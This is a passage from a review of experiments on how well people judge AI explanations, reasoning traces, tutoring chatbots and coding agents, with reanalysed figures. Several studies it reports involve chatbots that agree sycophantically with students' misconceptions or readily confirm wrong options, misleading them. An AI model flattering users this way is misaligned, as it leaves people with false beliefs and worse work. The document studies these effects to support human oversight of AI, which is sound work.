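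*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates between AI systems with advice from a single system arguing one side of a claim about COVID-19. The judges included people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were sceptical of it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after one-sided advice, which also tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. The gain from debate may not carry over to the kind of display that Palod and colleagues tested, because each side can answer the other in a debate but not in a static pair of arguments.

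Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a less favourable result with an AI that was right more often. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments improved accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of three points on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of nine points on those it got wrong. The overall figure may also be too noisy to show a gain confined to a quarter of the questions.

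In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers, without arguments for either, to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them. Seeing both answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but people did no worse than they had without help even on the questions the model got wrong, and their accuracy rose by about 10 points across all 122.

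### Readers who know something about the problem

Before showing the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Each table cell gives the share of correct judgements, then the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it at once | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
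|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who knew the solution did best when shown only the AI's answer, which they could compare with their own. The first column also reflects a different procedure, because these people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. It seems to rest on few judgements, since 61.5 per cent is what 8 correct out of 13 would give, so it is weak evidence that traces confuse people who know the subject.

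The other two columns describe the readers the experiment was meant to study. With no explanation, they did slightly worse than a coin toss. Among people who thought they might solve the problem, the two-sided display scored highest on both measures. Among those who couldn't solve it, the trace scored highest on both, by about two points. That last result counts somewhat against the claim that traces only persuade, because these readers are the least able to check a trace. They may have been using rougher signals, such as the number of hesitations and reversals in the trace. Summaries, which usually omit such signals, did have a lower d′ overall, although that difference could be due to chance.

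People's own knowledge can also produce good results that look like skilled checking. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They found that the people's knowledge of things the model didn't know had probably contributed. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and a person knows 20 answers out of 100 and defers to the model on the other 80. If the model is equally accurate on both sets, the person gets 20 + 48 = 68 right, which beats the model, without judging any of its arguments. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know, but the ability to assess arguments might remain useful for longer.

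### What a rating of "helpful" means

After each judgement, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They answered yes for 56.5 per cent of the traces, 64.0 per cent of the summaries, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided displays and 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments. The trace scored lowest even though it was the only display that came from the process itself, and the highest-scoring display was a post-hoc explanation.

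The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them:

| Display and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| For and against, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| For and against, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

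When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly everything, right or wrong (a d′ of about 0.2, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart), but they were much more selective when they didn't (about 0.8). The pattern reversed with the two-sided display, where people who found it helpful could tell right from wrong well and the rest almost not at all.

Palod and colleagues infer that people become worse at detecting errors as traces become more convincing. The counts are consistent with that, but people rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer. Someone who has just accepted an answer may be more inclined to say that the trace explained it, and someone who couldn't follow the trace may both reject the answer and call the trace unhelpful. Unlike the familiarity question, which people answered before they saw the AI's answer, these ratings can't separate the effect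 of a trace from the attitude of its reader. They do suggest that developers who adjust displays by asking users whether they helped would mostly learn how often users agreed with the AI.

### Why other experiments find only more agreement

Steps can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the steps themselves differ noticeably between the two. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the steps could hardly differ, because the AI's errors came from a rating it had never seen, so the only effect the experiment could find was more agreement with the AI. A long attempt at an exam problem gives readers more evidence, because the mistake that caused a wrong answer often appears in the text.

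In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found both patterns by changing the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved inferring the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after participants saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence was flat after the answer and rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

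The team then gave 80 people, 20 per display, LSAT questions along with answers from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. "Recovery" means that a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
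| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both rates, and people who read them were more accurate than the AI alone. The checking view predicts this result, and it is stronger than any result in the exam study. The groups are again small, and the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one is probably a misprint. People also failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

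A reader can check an explanation of an LSAT question against the passage, sentence by sentence, while a verbal description of shapes is hard to match to a picture. But this difference between the tasks can't fully explain the results, because reasoning summaries in the LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues raised trust without raising scores. Their answer-only group could question the AI and already solved most of the problems, so an explanation had less to add.

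The choice of comparison also affects what a study appears to find. Si and colleagues stress that people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right only 35 per cent of the time when the explanation was wrong. They were right 87 per cent of the time when it was correct. Without help, people were right about the same two sets of claims 49 and 61 per cent of the time. Since every claim was either true or false, these figures also show how often people's answers matched ChatGPT's. Explanations raised that rate from 61 to 87 per cent where ChatGPT was right and from 51 to 65 per cent where it was wrong. d′ therefore rose from about 0.25 to 0.74, alongside a large shift towards acceptance. The comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict it contained, but the pattern matches the one for traces in the exam study. The results for wrong explanations alone would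 suggest persuasion, while overall accuracy alone, which rose from 59 to 74 per cent, would suggest better judgement.

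## What studies of students have found

Students tend to ask an assistant about things they haven't learned yet, which are the things they are least able to check. They can also lose more from a bad step than someone who only wants the answer. Suppose an assistant simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both 6s. The answer is right, so someone who needed only the answer loses nothing. But a student who learns the step will cross out the 2s in 12/24 and get 1/4, when the answer is 1/2.

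Measuring how accurately students accept and reject answers misses this harm, because accepting 1/4 counts as a correct decision. Researchers can detect it only by giving students another problem later, without the assistant. Few studies have done this, and those described here mostly asked students to judge whole solutions or replies, not individual steps.

### Right answers from faulty tutoring

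In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI tutoring contains mistakes. Evaluators posed as students and asked five OpenAI models for help with the same 30 college algebra problems, telling each model to guide them without giving the answer. Two reviewers read each of the 150 dialogues and judged whether everything the model had written was correct. The table shows the average of their judgments.

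| Model | Final answer right | Whole dialogue correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 75% |
| o1-mini | 87% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 62% |
| All five | 89% | 57% |

The models reached the right final answer in 133 dialogues, but only about 85 dialogues were correct throughout. Assuming every fully correct dialogue ended in the right answer, about 48 of the 133 (36 per cent) contained a mistake along the way. A student who checked only the final answer would have missed these mistakes.

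These figures are for whole dialogues rather than individual steps, and a model has many chances to make a mistake in a long dialogue. If each dialogue contained ten statements that could be wrong, an error rate of about 5.5 per cent per statement would leave only 57 per cent of dialogues fully correct.

Some of the mistakes were in judging the student's work. The reviewers noted four cases in which a model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected the student's correct answer, and three in which it marked correct intermediate steps as wrong. Such errors may do more harm than arithmetic mistakes, because they give students a reason to abandon a method that works.

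The reviewers also rated 90 per cent of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, so at least a third of all dialogues were rated high quality and contained an error. A dialogue needed only 11 of 20 points for clarity, feedback, support, strategies and encouragement to earn that rating. Students can see these qualities, but they were a poor guide to whether the mathematics was right.

The ranking of the models is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues report a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.82 for the reviewers' verdicts on correctness, but the highest kappa possible with their own counts is about 0.76. For o1-preview, one reviewer found 22 fully correct dialogues and the other found 15.

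All five models are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes in college algebra, but most of the evidence on newer models' tutoring doesn't concern such mistakes. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models replied to the same student errors. The larger models came close to the experts in rated teaching quality, and replies that pressed the student for accuracy and reasoning were rated higher. But the algebra dialogues show that tutoring can be rated well and still contain wrong steps.

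Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested GPT-5.1 on two standard multiple-choice physics tests. They gave it a screenshot of each question 100 times and asked only for the letter of the answer. It chose correctly 76 per cent of the time on 20 mechanics questions and 57 per cent of the time on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. These rates cover only final answers, and some of the errors may come from misreading diagrams. It got three of the mechanics questions wrong every time, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. A student who doubted either of those answers and asked again would have received the same answer, and might have taken the repetition for confirmation.

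### Engineering students and wrong physics solutions

Deutsch and Oca then showed 38 engineering students at one institution four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two right and two wrong. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. Each solution gave the chosen option and a brief rationale. Students judged each solution as a whole, answering whether it was correct and rating their confidence on a three-point scale.

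| Solution | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Mechanics, right | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 of 38 (68.4%) |

The students rejected 92 per cent of the wrong solutions and accepted 79 per cent of the right ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a criterion of about +0.3, so they distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well and leaned towards rejecting. One passage in the paper's results states that they were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, which contradicts both the counts and the paper's discussion.

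These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions, because students accepted a wrong solution only six times. They reported high confidence in several of those cases, but most of their ratings were high whether or not their judgement was right. Six cases are too few to show that students are especially confident when they accept a wrong solution. The results do support the broader point that a student's confidence was a poor indicator of whether the judgement was correct.

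The tests cover basic concepts from introductory physics, so many of these students could have worked out the answer themselves and compared it with GPT-5.1's. But adults judging exam problems that most of them couldn't solve reached a d′ of only 0.57 with a full reasoning trace. No group of engineering students saw the chosen option without the rationale, so it isn't clear whether the rationale helped them.

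### Beginners and planted errors

In the study by Li, Song and colleagues (2025), *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 177 college students and adult learners worked through introductory statistics with a chatbot the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors, according to an account from Li's university (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). Participants also had an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button under it, and they earned a small bonus for doing so. They judged single replies as they came up, not the steps of a solution.

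On average, a learner had about a 15 per cent chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those whose chatbot made none.

For example, suppose the chatbot tells a learner that one extreme value shifts the median more than the mean, which is backwards. The learner then has to choose the better summary of incomes in a village with one millionaire, and picks the mean. The reply doesn't contradict itself, and a beginner has no earlier knowledge that conflicts with it. Li found that some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, while others assumed that the chatbot knew more than they did. Checking only the replies that conflict with existing beliefs is a sensible way for an expert to save time, but it gives a novice very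 little protection.

The 15 per cent rate could understate how many errors people noticed, since someone may doubt a reply without pressing a button. But the low practice scores suggest that most errors went unnoticed. Those scores don't show how long the harm lasts, because a wrong answer given minutes after reading a wrong fact shows that the learner relied on it and perhaps nothing more. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and people's belief in their own ability, but the design was quasi-experimental, so some of the difference might come from who was in each group.

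Knowledge of the subject is only one possible reason for the gap between 92 per cent and 15 per cent. The engineering students had to judge each of four solutions, so they couldn't overlook one. The statistics learners had problems to finish and could report any errors they noticed, which is much closer to ordinary studying.

In a randomised experiment presented at the same conference in 2025, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve maths problems in an online tutoring system. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth received none. To measure learning, the researchers asked everyone the same questions before and after each lesson. Learners also rated the accuracy of the feedback, but they didn't have to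 find the faulty step.

Learners with accurate feedback improved more than those with none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. The learners given wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than those without feedback. Groups that received more errors considered the feedback less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and thought harder. This is plausible, since earlier research has found that studying and correcting wrong solutions can improve understanding.

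This result isn't reassuring about everyday assistants, which mix good and bad steps. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is the closer match to them, and it showed no significant gain. Learners notice sooner when feedback is always wrong. The experiment doesn't establish that occasional errors are worse than constant ones, because the lack of a significant gain in one group may be due to chance. But it suggests that the harm depends on whether learners realise they need to think for themselves, which most of the statistics learners did not.

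The result on usefulness can't be used here because the abstract contradicts itself. According to one sentence, learners rated the always-wrong feedback as more useful than the other kinds, but according to a later one, usefulness fell as errors increased.

### What warnings change

If learners' main problem is that they don't think to check, a reminder might be enough. Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested such a reminder in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, using a database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. Of the course's 219 students, 199 completed the assignment, for bonus marks. They first answered a difficult question alone, ticking all that applied of five options, and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4.

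The experiment had a three-by-two design. Before using the tutor, each student read its full system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), a short summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text. Separately, for half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information. Students judged only their own final answer, not the tutor's steps.

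The tutor often misled students on this question, though the researchers hadn't planned for it to be wrong. One of the options was "None of these", and students tended to ask whether a particular option, such as C, was correct. The researchers suspect the model agreed too readily. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by an average of 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

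At the start of the study, students gave an average rating of 3.15 out of 7 to a statement that they trusted chatbots to be accurate. This general scepticism didn't stop them from following bad advice on a specific question. The instructor's approval of the tutor may have mattered more, since several students cited it as a reason to trust the answers. One student wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

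Students who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't. The p-value was 0.06, and the published averages and spreads are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about zero to 0.18 marks. Students with disclaimers also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26), which could easily be chance, and wrote somewhat longer messages to the tutor (26 words against 22). According to the paper's discussion, disclaimers improved performance, but both groups lost marks on average, so disclaimers may at best have reduced the loss. Neither kind of disclosure improved scores, though confidence rose less among students who read the full system prompt.

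The tutor was misleading on this question, so anything that made students ignore it would have looked beneficial. A disclaimer under every reply doesn't indicate which replies are wrong, so it can help students tell correct replies from wrong ones only if it gets them to check.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied what younger students do after a warning. In autumn 2025, 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practised systems of linear equations with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. In one version, a pop-up warned that Maddox could make mistakes and asked students to think critically. In the other, it asked them only to read his messages carefully. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance.

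Students warned about the source of the hints asked for more of them, 1.09 per problem step against 0.75 for the others. They made about as many errors and took about as long, with no significant difference in either. Some may have wanted a second hint to test the first, some may have felt less sure of themselves, and some may have just clicked through the hints for an answer.

The researchers only logged what the students did, without having them judge steps, solutions or facts, so the logs can't separate these explanations. There were no errors to catch, so the experiment also can't show whether a warning helps students resist a wrong hint. The researchers had also planned to compare test scores, but many students missed the second test because classes were cancelled.

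Other changes to the chatbot's wording have had partial success. In a follow-up to the statistics study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty and one that wrote shorter replies. Learners again worked with whole replies in a science or maths lesson. Constant uncertainty led them to adopt fewer wrong replies but had mixed effects on learning. The researchers call for signals that learners can believe, and for ways to keep people working at the material when they stop using the chatbot.

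Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but didn't lead learners to consult other sources more. Showing learners a long reasoning trace so that they can check the logic may therefore make faulty logic harder to find. However, nobody in this experiment read a trace, and shortening a reply can also remove a premise that the reader needs.

### A chatbot that agrees with the student

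Students who hold a misconception often include it in their questions to a chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the chatbot agrees, a tendency called sycophancy. Twenty-four undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to improve two faulty prediction programs, one with a chatbot that agreed with them and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Each program had four planted problems, such as badly unbalanced data.

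Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model, which could see the solutions, first worked out what the student had got wrong and passed this on. The researchers instructed the agreeing chatbot to support the student's view anyway and gave the other no extra instructions.

The researchers scored each repaired program from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (as good as a version with all four problems fixed). Students averaged 49.3 with the correcting chatbot and 4.8 with the agreeing one. They asked questions containing misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, but they spent 47 per cent of their working time following unhelpful advice from the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3 per cent for the correcting one. One student asked a mistaken question, got confident but irrelevant code in reply, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. The student explained afterwards, "when I don't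 know, I just follow the chatbot".

Students in this study judged open-ended advice rather than marked steps, but the researchers also measured individual beliefs. Before and after each task, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Students who used the correcting chatbot became less confident in their wrong beliefs, while wrong beliefs barely changed with the agreeing chatbot. Neither chatbot changed correct beliefs much. The paper describes this as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions, but the ratings fit a milder description, that the agreeing chatbot failed to correct them.

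Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. Their ratings of the two for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment didn't differ significantly, and some who saw a difference in the replies attributed it to how they had phrased their questions. One student believed that a program wasn't overfitting (matching its training data too closely to work on new data), dismissed the chatbot's accurate correction, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

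The comparison overstates what a student would gain from a more critical assistant, because a model that had seen the answers gave the correcting chatbot a list of the student's misconceptions. An ordinary assistant has to spot them unaided. The result also provides little direct evidence about reasoning traces. But a trace may leave out the influence of agreement with the user, so reading the steps behind an agreeable answer might not have alerted these students to the problem.

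### Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject

The studies disagree on whether students get better at judging AI reasoning with practice. Among the engineering students, more frequent users of AI judged fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). But among the statistics learners, those with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. In the debugging study, the agreeing chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used language models frequently.

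The first finding is weaker than it looks because Deutsch and Oca correlated AI use with the total number of correct judgements, although they present the result as a link between AI use and failure to detect wrong solutions. Of the 22 incorrect judgements in the study, 16 were rejections of correct solutions, 12 of them on a single question. Heavy users of AI may therefore have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. All three findings are also correlations within small or unusual samples, and students who use AI a lot may differ in other ways, such as how well they know the subject.

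The findings on prior knowledge are more consistent. In the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, learners who began with higher scores were better at recognising wrong feedback. In the statistics study, errors lowered practice scores more for learners who started with less knowledge, and also more for women. Non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Stevens News reports that Li suggests withholding chatbots until students have learned the basics, for instance until they are revising for a test. But a student who has just failed to understand a lecture has the most reason to ask for another explanation.

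### Children and deliberately wrong replies

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. The learners set each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, and chose how confident it should sound. In the version for older students, each test reply included a section of reasoning, an answer and a bar showing the model's confidence. Students could compare replies from two models or ask a second model to check the facts. They evaluated whole replies and whole chatbots more than individual reasoning steps.

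The researchers also made some replies wrong without telling the students. A separate model graded each student's settings for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to include a material error while keeping it fluent and in character. The errors stopped once the settings improved.

The main findings concern how the children built their chatbots and reasoned about trust, not what share of the false replies they caught. Students aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots to sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because the chatbots did what their makers intended. Younger students generally tied trust to whether a chatbot fulfilled its purpose, while older students tied it to openness and to confidence that matched the chatbot's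 knowledge. The age comparison is exploratory, with only 24 students from grades 6 and 7 and 15 from grades 9 to 12.

In Lee and See's terms, the younger children judged trust by purpose, and the older ones gave more weight to process and performance. A child who calls a chatbot trustworthy may not mean that its answers are true, so a high trust rating after a false reply doesn't prove that the child believed it.

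A detection rate would also be hard to interpret, because children who wrote vague settings saw more false replies than those who wrote clear ones. The design may also have misled children. A child who noticed that the errors stopped after a rewrite could conclude that clear instructions make a chatbot reliable, but GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answers to clearly worded physics questions 100 times in a row.

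## Whether findings from education hold for open-ended use

Engineering students rejected 92 per cent of the wrong physics solutions in Deutsch and Oca's experiment, while statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study reported only about 15 per cent of a chatbot's errors. It isn't obvious which figure, if either, applies to an accountant reading an AI assistant's explanation of a tax rule.

The four views predict different results. The checking view predicts that people who know their field and have something to lose will check at least as well at work as students do in an exercise. On the persuasion view, quizzes overstate readers' judgment by prompting them to use it, so readers will accept more wrong answers without that prompt. The assisted-checking view also predicts a drop in performance, but because everyday use lacks the question, short text and marking that help readers check.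 The misreport view predicts little change, since in either setting readers can't see an influence that the steps leave out.

### What changes outside the classroom

| | Set exercise | Everyday use | Likely effect on detection in everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | One right answer, which somebody knows | Often several acceptable answers, or none that anyone can confirm | Lower |
| Feedback | Marks or a solution soon afterwards | Errors may surface much later or never | Lower |
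| Instructions | Judge the answer or find the error | Get something done | Lower |
| Length of trace | Usually a few steps | A few lines to many pages | Lower for long traces |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually small | Nothing at all, or a job | Higher when much is at stake, lower when little is |
| Reader's knowledge | Still learning the subject | Anything from expert to beginner | Higher in the reader's own field, lower outside it |

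Researchers have tested few of these differences directly. The clearest result concerns the consequences of a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance in their maze study. Li and colleagues found that shorter chatbot replies helped learners detect logical fallacies, but nobody seems to have compared how many errors people find in long and short versions of the same trace.

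There also seems to be no experiment in which some readers were told to look for errors and others were not. The disclaimers that Bo and colleagues tested come close, and they helped on law-school questions but not on jellybean estimates. It would also be useful to compare matched questions with and without a single right answer. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so studies mostly compare people who already differ in it.

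Some evidence on feedback comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills work on six functions each with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program itself. The agent's code was correct for two functions and failed the automatic checks for two others. For the remaining two, the code had a "silent" defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

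After three functions, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. The study had no comparison group that continued without feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more watchful, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. If the pattern holds, people who use a reliable assistant will be less watchful most of the time, because it rarely fails.

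### How often people check in ordinary use

AI companies could count how often users open the reasoning panel, but no such counts seem to be public. Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed for ReasonDiag said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. But Chen and colleagues chose these users for their familiarity with reasoning models, and concluded from later interviews that people debug traces occasionally, not daily. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source, even though sources were one click away.

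*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) measured what users do in conversations with Claude. A model classified whether each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 contained certain behaviours. The index uses "artifacts" to mean outputs such as documents, code and apps.

| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified context that Claude might be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
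| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts that mattered | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

These figures don't measure how often users caught faulty reasoning, because the index didn't record whether Claude was right. If its reasoning was faulty in 5 per cent of the conversations, users who questioned it in 15.8 per cent of them could have caught every fault, or fewer than one in six if they questioned it at random.

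The sample includes only conversations with several substantive exchanges. It leaves out people who read one reply, believed it and left, so the rates for all use are probably lower. But the classifier couldn't detect checks made outside the conversation, such as using a search engine, testing code or asking a colleague. Such checks could also explain the lower rates for artifacts, since people can try out an app without saying so. Anthropic suggests this explanation, along with the possibility that polished work looks as if it needs no checking.

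In about one conversation in five, users noticed that Claude might lack context. This is some evidence that conversation can reduce the problem in the hiring experiment, where participants couldn't tell the AI what it didn't know. However, the index can't measure how often users failed to notice missing context.

Surveys give a more flattering picture. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly for examples of how they used it. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of 936 examples (59 per cent). This figure covers much more than checking, since it includes setting goals, rewording a request and adjusting the tone of an email. The survey also explained critical thinking with examples before asking about it, which may have encouraged participants to recognise it in their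 own work.

Of the 319 workers surveyed, 114 described comparing an AI's output with an outside source, and 23 described checking the sources it cited. One nurse compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Workers who didn't think critically often said that they trusted the tool, that the task was trivial or that they had no time. A sales representative with a daily quota said that he used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result.

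Greater confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking, and this was the strongest association among the measures of confidence. Each extra point on a five-point scale went with about half the odds of reporting any critical thinking. For a worker with a 59 per cent chance, one more point would correspond to a chance of roughly 42 per cent. Greater confidence in one's own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, went with more critical thinking. The survey didn't test whether the outputs were right, so these results don't show that the workers trusted AI too much.

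### When the work runs to many steps

An agent that books travel or researches prices produces a record of its actions as well as its reasoning. Reading 300 actions at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand.

Many deployed agents don't run for hundreds of actions unattended. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Nearly three quarters relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. About a third of the systems ran for more than ten steps, though, and direct evidence on how well people check runs of hundreds of actions seems to be lacking.

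The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent did not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

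In such a case, the agent's plan to find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract can be sensible, but the agent makes a mistake in carrying it out. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process, compared with 65 per cent when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so this is weak evidence about the displays themselves.

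The third study gave people the agent's ordinary trace for some tasks and, for others, a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. Participants' overall accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the ordinary trace and 77.1 per cent with the new display.

The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and accepted 22 of 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new display. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from right answers. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7 with the new display. The new display didn't help this group catch more errors, but the study had too few people to rule out a useful improvement.

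These participants knew their job was to judge the answer and could search the web, but they still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. People who come back to a finished task between meetings would probably miss more.

### The case for carrying results over

People seem to have similar reading habits in education and in open-ended use. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students an exercise and an optional chatbot that couldn't solve it directly. Of the 23 who used the chatbot, most eventually asked for a complete solution. Students often submitted wrong code from the chatbot, pasted the error message back and asked for a fix, without working out what had gone wrong.

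The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but regular users of newer tools describe a similar routine. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 of them, including four professionals. One professional used to examine an AI's work but stopped once it was "doing a good job". A graduate student rarely looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

Many adults also lack expertise in what they ask about, which is often why they ask. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 58 workers said they had difficulty inspecting an AI's response, for instance because they didn't know the subject. A lawyer asking about roof insulation may be no better able to judge the response than a student asking about medians.

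Even skilled people miss many errors. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects, compared with 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 17 per cent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. For 79 per cent of the missed defects with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was also a poor guide for the engineering students.

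### The case against

The same figures for skill can support the opposite conclusion. Advanced programmers fixed more than three times as many silent defects as beginners, so results from novices would badly understate what experts can do. The comparison included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but in the student studies too, learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback.

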